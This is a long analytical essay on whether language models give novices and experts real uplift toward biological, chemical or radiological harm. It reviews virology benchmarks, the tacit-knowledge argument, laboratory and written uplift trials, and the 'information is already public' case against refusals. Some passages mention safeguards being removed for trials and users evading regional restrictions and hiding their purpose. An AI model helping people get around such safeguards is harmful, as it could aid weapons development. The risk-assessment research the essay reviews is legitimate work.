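Models can also go wrong by agreeing with a mistaken user. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that, in the company's own test, the model gave up a correct answer for a user's confident wrong one only 0.04% of the time. This is encouraging, but novices often have no opinion to begin with and get the mistake from the model, which the test doesn't cover.

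Older sources give readers more clues to judge what they read. A service sheet has the manufacturer's name and a date on it. A forum shows that two people disagree about lubricant, even if a beginner can't tell who is right. A model can blend all of this into one paragraph that leaves out the disagreement. Focus groups run by Zhou and colleagues named untraceable sources as one of the main differences between models and traditional health information. Models with search tools can link to the pages they used, which helps, but the reader then has to open and understand those pages, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

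Some bad advice contains no false statements. One professional in the focus groups gave the example of telling someone with an abusive partner to set clear boundaries. This sounds sensible, but announcing boundaries to the partner can set off more violence. A frightened person reading the answer alone might miss that danger, though someone who works with survivors would probably see it at once. The study involved only 20 people and did not measure how often models give such advice, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of their frequency.

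Errors also help explain why experts disagree about how useful a model is. In its misuse tests, Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, the score for no more help than a textbook or a simple web search.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Diagnosis looks more like an expert's skill than anything else a model does with scattered information. A well-known test of it in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about practical laboratory work with viruses and focus on why an experiment failed. The researchers left out overtly hazardous material and tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet.

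On a virology test, expert virologists who could use the internet scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested at the time, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) considered the test substantially more informative than two other common biology tests, partly because it covers knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down.

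The experts' average of 22.1% is low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question offers several statements, and the person has to choose all the correct ones and no others. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one independently. A person who judges 74% of the statements correctly would get only 22% of the questions right. To reach 58%, they would need to judge about 90% of the statements correctly. The gap between experts and models is real, but it would look smaller if each statement were scored separately.

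Models have improved since then. In April 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. Anthropic's September 2026 results put Mythos 5.1 at 58%, the earlier Mythos 5 at 59% and Claude Opus 5 at 55%. Small differences between these scores mean little. Under an older version of Anthropic's testing software, Opus 5 scored higher (59%) than Mythos 5 (56%).

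GPT-5.5's high score on the virology test probably isn't just a result of the format, even though choosing among statements is easier than thinking of an answer. Another SecureBio test, World Class Bio, requires written answers to 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it and beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their field.

A stronger objection is that neither test requires anyone to do an experiment. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is hard to interpret. A virologist also knows things that exams don't cover, such as how healthy cells usually look in their own laboratory. The scores show that models can give better written troubleshooting advice than most specialists, but not whether a beginner could describe the problem well enough to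 get that advice and then follow it.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". If a dangerous project depends mostly on knowledge that people can't put into words, a machine that works with text can offer only limited help.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known version of this argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement that took years to learn from older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nobody trained a new generation, the ability to design these weapons could partly disappear even if the documents survived. They also noted that Soviet physicists received a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and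 still needed about four years to test their own. A uranium shortage caused some of that delay, however, so not all of it can be attributed to gaps in the description.

In a harmless example, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found no group that had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser.

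Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that state programmes with large budgets repeatedly fell short of their aims, partly because poor management and secrecy kept people from learning from each other. One of her cases is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and members with scientific training but failed in its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s. It then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo in 1995. Scholars still disagree about how much of the biological failure came from missing skills and how much from bad organisation.

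The Nth Country Experiment is evidence to the contrary. In May 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began paying young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. The three men had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. The experiment ended in April 1967 after three person-years of work. According to a heavily redacted summary, the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

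The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that capable people could replace much of a weapons designer's experience with reading and calculation, but weaker evidence about everyone else. The participants were trained physicists with technical support, a salary, plenty of time and no risk of arrest. They also produced only a design, whereas much of the tacit knowledge in a weapons programme concerns making and testing things.

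In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They identify the elements that make a technical project succeed, using past efforts to document laboratory procedures and cases such as a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed difficult chemical work and built an explosive. They conclude that models can put these elements into words. They then questioned three 2024 models about a virology task and report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance. From this they conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

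The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can get further than a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument would predict. But his attack was in 2011, before useful language models existed, so he didn't need one. His is also a single success, and people who try something similar and give up rarely leave a record, so we can't work out a success rate from his case or from Aum's failure. The conversations with the models have a different weakness, because experts can confirm that instructions are accurate without showing that a beginner could carry them out. The conversations do undermine the claim that models' answers can't contain the relevant knowledge at all.

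The most direct evidence that models can put into words what experts leave unsaid comes from a study of teaching children arithmetic. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, started with conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and told it to work out how the experts think.

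They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave them different guides and had them reply to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care. The final analysis covered 456 people.

| Guide given to the novices | How far their replies fell short of the experts' |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
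| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The minus sign means that novices with the last guide scored slightly higher than the experts, though the difference was not statistically significant. That guide beat the experts' own explanation by about half a point. About four-fifths of that gain came from more caring replies, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement. The experts did both, but their own guide listed them only among many other options.

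The result supports the idea that a model can extract a skill from examples when the people who have it can't explain it well, but the evidence has clear limits. GPT-4o both wrote the guide and marked the replies, and a model may give higher marks to replies that follow its own advice. The researchers reduced this concern by checking its marking against experienced tutors and repeating parts of the work with other models. The examples also contained the whole skill, because a reply to a pupil is made entirely of words. GPT-4o did no better than the interviews when it had no conversations to study. To extract laboratory skills this way, a model would probably need detailed records of experts at the bench, including their mistakes, and written reports tend to leave most of that out.

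People on both sides often use "tacit knowledge" to mean different things. Some of what a watchmaker knows is missing from the manuals only because nobody thought it worth writing down, such as working over a white cloth so that a dropped screw is easy to see. Hobbyists have since posted much of this online, and models have learned from it. Ho and Berg distinguish this kind of knowledge from somatic tacit knowledge, which is physical skill learned by doing. Advice, such as to practise on a cheap movement first, can help a beginner learn a physical skill faster, but it can't replace the practice.

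Ho and Berg think sceptics may overrate physical skill as an obstacle, since virologists don't generally consider it much bigger than the others. One of those others is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which a text-based test barely measures. In June 2025 they concluded that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in which people do the physical work. AI developers' published evaluations had not yet included such trials.

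## What experiments found when the baseline was the open web

Researchers began the first large trial of that kind in the same month, with the internet alone as the baseline. They can express uplift in two ways. If p₁ is the success rate with a model and p₀ is the rate with the baseline resources, then:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

An AI model that raises the success rate from 1% to 4% multiplies it by 4 but adds only 3 successes per hundred attempts, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 20. The difference shows how many more people succeed, while the ratio is more useful for guessing about tasks that are too dangerous to test. In the simple model of stages, the ratio stayed the same however hard the hands-on work was, so a ratio measured on a safe task may roughly hold for a harder one. But ratios are unstable when few people succeed. If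 only two people in the baseline group succeeded, the ratio would have doubled had one of them failed.

### Two early studies

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 RAND study. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to write plans for a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Experts found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). The models dated from the summer of 2023.

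OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone answered five written questions about stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 saved no time.

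The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI had given them a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Their larger gain could have come from their expertise, the lack of refusals or chance. Search histories showed that participants could find detailed published methods more easily than OpenAI had expected, so the internet was a strong baseline for this kind of written work.

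### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that began in June 2025. Active Site, a Massachusetts nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so many of these laboratory novices knew some biology.

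The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to use cells to produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease. These tasks represent parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and in using language models. Participants also had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

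The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. They could read forums but not post on them, and staff blocked the AI summaries in search results. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

Four people with models finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. With so few successes, both estimates are very uncertain. By a standard calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher with models. A huge gain is therefore unlikely, but a doubling of the success rate is just within that range.

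Results short of the final goal were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% versus 62.5%), but excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who starts a task early gets counted at several steps in a row.

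After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with language models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models could therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32.

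The trial was large for its kind but too small for such hard tasks. Its designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is decent evidence against the dramatic effects people had predicted from written tests, but it does little to rule out moderate ones.

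Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This may be because seeing someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

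The novices' instructions were often bad, so these results don't show that they failed only for lack of manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to do the desk work of choosing the right pieces and a method for joining them before doing anything at the bench.

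Sixty people with access to models requested materials for the task, and Active Site counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

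If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis also leaves out the internet group, who faced the same choice and requested the correct materials about as often, so it can't be used to estimate how much a better model would have widened the gap between the groups. It does show that much of the failure happened at a stage where a better model could help.

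*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, with results more favorable to the models. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a routine job that takes three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The laboratory paid for the study, and OpenAI supplied the models.

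On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in o1's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the group without o1 as three, although its description of the attempts adds up to two. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which makes it hard to know what either group could have done alone.

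The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed as people worked. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the Active Site results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the results.

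| Share of novices finishing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, and their biggest mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to finish with only the internet, more than four times the real figure. People who do something every day may forget how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

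The institute also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a repeat trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of people without them did, the median was 0.7%. In that scenario, success in the lab is five times as likely with a model, but their risk estimate rises much less, presumably because an outbreak depends on many other things.

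The forecasters expected 7% of people with models to finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts now look low, since they came before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many participants had failed because of bad advice on points that newer models get right.

### The same models on written tests

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found far larger gains on work done at a computer. Their team, from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, used eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models. Participants had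 up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they grow faster than the chance itself. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is an increase of 12 to 13 percentage points, to roughly three and a half times the original level.

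The gains varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With models | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 4.0 |
| A biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The virology test has the highest ratio, but the coding task has by far the largest difference. Models didn't help on the long-form task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. That would fit the idea that models help most with scattered information. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the explanation is only a guess.

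With models, the novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time. On the fourth test, which covered molecular biology, the experts scored higher, at 32.5% to 25.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely reduced dangerous use. The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Participants were answering exam questions, many of which may never have triggered a refusal, so some participants may have shown no difficulty because they never encountered the safeguards.

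### Plans for four kinds of weapon

Most trials cover only biology, but a study published in July 2026 by Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. They report 527 participants, although their group sizes add up to 531. The participants had limited training in the relevant science. Each wrote a plan for an attack in a fictional scenario but didn't carry out any part of it.

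The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One used only a traditional search engine, and another had an unreleased AI model from the start. The third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This let the researchers measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. Experts in the science and in terrorist operations graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

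Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift in advance. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans, and each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The rule is demanding, so a domain that failed it could still have seen some uplift. For chemical weapons, the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science.

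The experts also judged 69% of the model's chemical instructions and 68% of its radiological instructions to be as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet the chemical plans didn't meet the test for material uplift. A trial needs a comparison group because a model can give excellent instructions and still add little if people can do about as well with a search engine.

Amazon then trained the model on examples of the requests that had caused the problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. The trial was useful because it found a specific weakness before release. The repeated tests show that the fix worked for the ways of using the model that the researchers tested, but a determined attacker might try others.

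### Novices or experts

Anthropic has run several planning trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

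In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covered two more human trials. In one, trained biologists wrote a virology protocol. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. An anonymous wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives an average of 11.6 for people with only the internet. It also gives 6.5 rather than 6.6 for Opus 4.6, so its numbers need some caution.

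If these figures are right, protocols written with the better model had fewer than half as many critical failures as those written with the internet alone. A protocol with four critical failures still doesn't work, so a trial that counted only working protocols would have found no uplift. Counting failures shows how fast people are approaching a working protocol before anyone produces one.

By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups planning an attack. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later model, MCNAIR urged the company to expand its tests with people.

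Researchers disagree about whether such trials should focus on novices or experts. Novices are far more numerous, so even a small gain for each of them could matter. They are also easier to study. Active Site found 153 people who had barely worked in a laboratory, but experienced virologists vary in their skills, and few could spare eight weeks for a trial.

The argument for testing experts is that they will benefit first. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they can get something useful from a model that would only mislead a beginner. If companies wait until novices succeed, they may miss when the model became dangerous for experts to use. Some past attackers, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, also had scientific training.

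Both sides can be right, because experts could reach a dangerous level first while novices could gain the most as models improve. In the earlier example of a 20-step procedure, the expert started with much better odds, but the novice gained more when the model made fewer errors. A trial that finds little uplift for novices therefore provides almost no evidence about experts.

One way to test experts despite their differences is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and compare the results. Half would start with the model in case practice on the first task helps with the second. The hard part is finding two equally difficult tasks. In an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the Active Site trial adds that success is difficult even to define in a trial on original research, because nobody has a correct result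 to compare with.

### Why the trials disagree

Hong and colleagues found that access to AI barely changed the share of people who finished, while Zhang and colleagues found that it more than tripled accuracy. Both trials took place in 2025 and offered many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference. Safeguards can't explain it either, because Active Site, which ran the Hong trial, had the safety filters turned off and still found less uplift.

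The most obvious explanation is that the tasks differ. A participant can get full marks on a written test by copying a model's correct answer, but in the lab they still have to carry out the work. Active Site's main measure also required participants to complete three difficult tasks in a row. A small gain at each stage is hard to detect when only nine of 153 participants finish all three.

Tasks can also be so easy that nearly everyone succeeds without a model, which leaves it little room to help. Most of the Los Alamos participants without AI got through the first day, and more than half of Active Site's internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher. The cell result also supports *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks. Judgement about unfamiliar failures takes much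 longer to develop.

Another explanation is that people often get less from a model than it can provide. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, but o3 had scored 43.8% on its own. Many novices would have scored higher by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

In the laboratory, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. They had to notice that something looked odd and describe it themselves, without a clear exam question to paste in, and 40% of them never sent a model a photograph. As the METR essay points out, such a trial measures the model and the user together, so it may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better software.

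Other features of the Active Site trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had free materials, a working laboratory and no reason to hide what they were doing. Someone planning an attack would have to arrange the materials and laboratory alone or trust others with the secret. But an attacker might also be more determined than a student on an hourly wage, could work for longer than eight weeks and could ask people for help under a false pretext. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, so we can't infer the real-world risk from the 5.2% success rate alone.

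### The baseline keeps moving

Companies have already replaced most of the models in these trials. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was still running. Newer models have scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, and in September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a further advance in scientific reasoning. The 2025 results are therefore best treated as a starting point. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents them that way, and Active Site wants researchers to repeat the trial as models improve.

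According to the METR essay, time is a bigger obstacle to running large trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written biology test, but it took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests. If a trial found a problem after release, a company could still tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, though not on a downloaded one.

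Ordinary web search has also changed and now includes AI answers. Active Site blocked AI summaries for its internet group, and Zhang and colleagues told their internet group to use a Google tab that omits them. Both studies could therefore cleanly measure what language models add to the older web, but fewer and fewer people use that web.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people can do a task with the older web, 25% with a search engine that includes AI answers, and 30% with the newest model. The uplift from the newest model is 20 points against the older web but only 5 points against the search engine people already have. The 20-point figure measures how much language models as a whole have changed what people can do, and the 5-point figure measures what this particular model would add.

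A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to care about the smaller figure, because withholding the model wouldn't remove the AI answers in ordinary search. But if every company uses the latest products as its baseline, each new model can look like a minor step. Five releases that each add 4 points would raise the success rate by 20 points, but each trial would show a gain of only 4. Researchers can avoid this by including a group that uses only the older web alongside one that uses current tools.

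## The argument that the information is already public

If a search engine already gives people most of what a model can tell them, a refusal may do little except inconvenience the person who asked. Written out in full, this argument against safeguards has five steps:

1. Anyone can find what the model would say somewhere else.
2. A person set on causing harm would find it there.
3. The model therefore adds no risk by answering.
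4. Refusals burden honest users.
5. The model should therefore answer.

Taken literally, the argument would also imply that search engines added nothing to libraries, which is false. Its most careful defenders claim only that the added risk is small, or that nobody has shown it to be large.

### The marginal-risk version

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools, such as web search, or with other models. The paper is about open-weight models, but the method works for any model. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, and looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk. The analyst then considers how easily new defences could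 reduce the added risk and states what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

Under their framework, the marginal risk depends on the use. They rated it as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open models still caused clear harm because they made the work much easier for people without the skill.

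The low rating for software flaws applies to early 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic believed that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals, according to the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026).

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the best evidence-based case for this argument, reviewing the published trials on language models and biological attacks. A 2023 study concluded that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using the internet. The RAND and OpenAI studies had one and found no significant difference between the groups. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't publish enough detail to check it. In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology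 also concluded that language models didn't significantly increase the risk, because they offered nothing new beyond the internet.

Peppin and colleagues also argued that obtaining information is only an early stage of an attack, which then requires materials, a laboratory and trained people. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They therefore wanted researchers to study every stage of an attack instead of testing what information models can provide.

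This was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, though a study of 15 teams can easily find no significant difference when a real one exists. That reading is no longer a good summary, because Amazon's 2026 trial found a material gain for one kind of weapon plan, and novices have done far better on written biology tests with models than without. The Active Site trial, which did include laboratory work, fits the sceptics' view better.

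The argument is therefore strongest when applied to particular questions. If people can already get equally usable help with a question elsewhere, refusing to answer it prevents very little harm and makes things harder for honest users. This seems right to me, but it depends on comparing the model's help with what is available elsewhere, which developers rarely do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the marginal-risk approach but reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm an open-weight model will do later, because users can retrain it.

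### Answers that no book contains

Some of a model's answers aren't available anywhere else. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, but a would-be attacker could not have looked them up. To keep it that way, the companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including the ones they use internally, so that these don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

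The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Until other organisations do the same, a model that explained the weaknesses to anyone who asked would provide information that people could not find in a library or through a search engine.

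A defender of the argument can reply that secrecy won't last. Anthropic and OpenAI make part of this case themselves, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and noting that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. Two companies also found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could. Even the announcement makes rediscovery a little more likely, since it tells other researchers that there is something to find.

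But this reply replaces "the information is already public" with "somebody else will discover it eventually", which is a different claim. Joliot recognised with fission in 1939 that a secret won't last if other capable laboratories stay outside the agreement to keep it. A temporary secret can still be worth keeping, because if a rival needs another year to make the discovery, defenders have that year to replace the vulnerable systems.

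Discoveries like this are rare, but many everyday answers aren't in any book either. Suppose someone fits a new spring to an old watch, and the watch stops after an hour. Repair manuals list the general causes, but none describes what this owner did to this watch. If a model identifies the mistake by asking the owner the right questions, it has produced something new, even if every fact it used was public. An experienced repairer would have done the same for the watch, but a person planning an attack takes a risk by describing a failed step to an expert.

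The argument that people can find the answer elsewhere is strongest for plain facts. Even then, a public fact may have been too hard for most people to find in practice.

### More people might try

The next step in the argument is that anyone set on causing harm would find the information without a model. This is plausible for a trained person with months to spare, but less so for someone who would have given up after a week or never started. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued early in the debate that language models could lower the barriers to misuse by making existing capabilities accessible to more people, without creating new ones.

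An invented example shows how much the number of people could matter:

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| The model improves each attempt | 100 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| The model attracts more people | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Both | 300 | 1.4% | 4.2 |

Most of the increase from 1 to 4.2 comes from the extra attempts. An uplift trial compares only the first two rows, because the researchers decide how many people take part. A participant who would never have tried without a model is still placed in the internet group and paid by the hour.

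The smaller effect would also be hard to detect in a trial. By a standard calculation, researchers would need more than 11,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 1% and 1.4%.

The total rises even if the newcomers are less capable. If the original 100 people succeed 1.4% of the time and the 200 newcomers 0.7% of the time, the expected number of successes is still 2.8.

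One reply is that the example assumes, without showing, that easier access would triple the number of attempts. Very few people want to cause mass harm, and the difficulty of reading scientific papers may not be what stops them. Easier access could raise the number of attempts from 100 to 101 instead of 300.

There is little evidence either way. McPhillips reports that Anthropic examined 30 days of activity on its models and found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning. The company couldn't tell whether the users intended harm or were doing legitimate science. It described five cases in detail, including work on bird flu and toxins, in which users had evaded regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research.

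These figures don't show that attempts are rising, because they cover a single month with no earlier count, and some or all of the 35 efforts may have been harmless. The users in the five detailed cases were working scientists, so those cases provide little evidence about whether models attract novices. A later count could be higher simply because Anthropic had more users or better detection. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked the activity voluntarily and that no law requires such safeguards, so other companies may not be collecting comparable figures.

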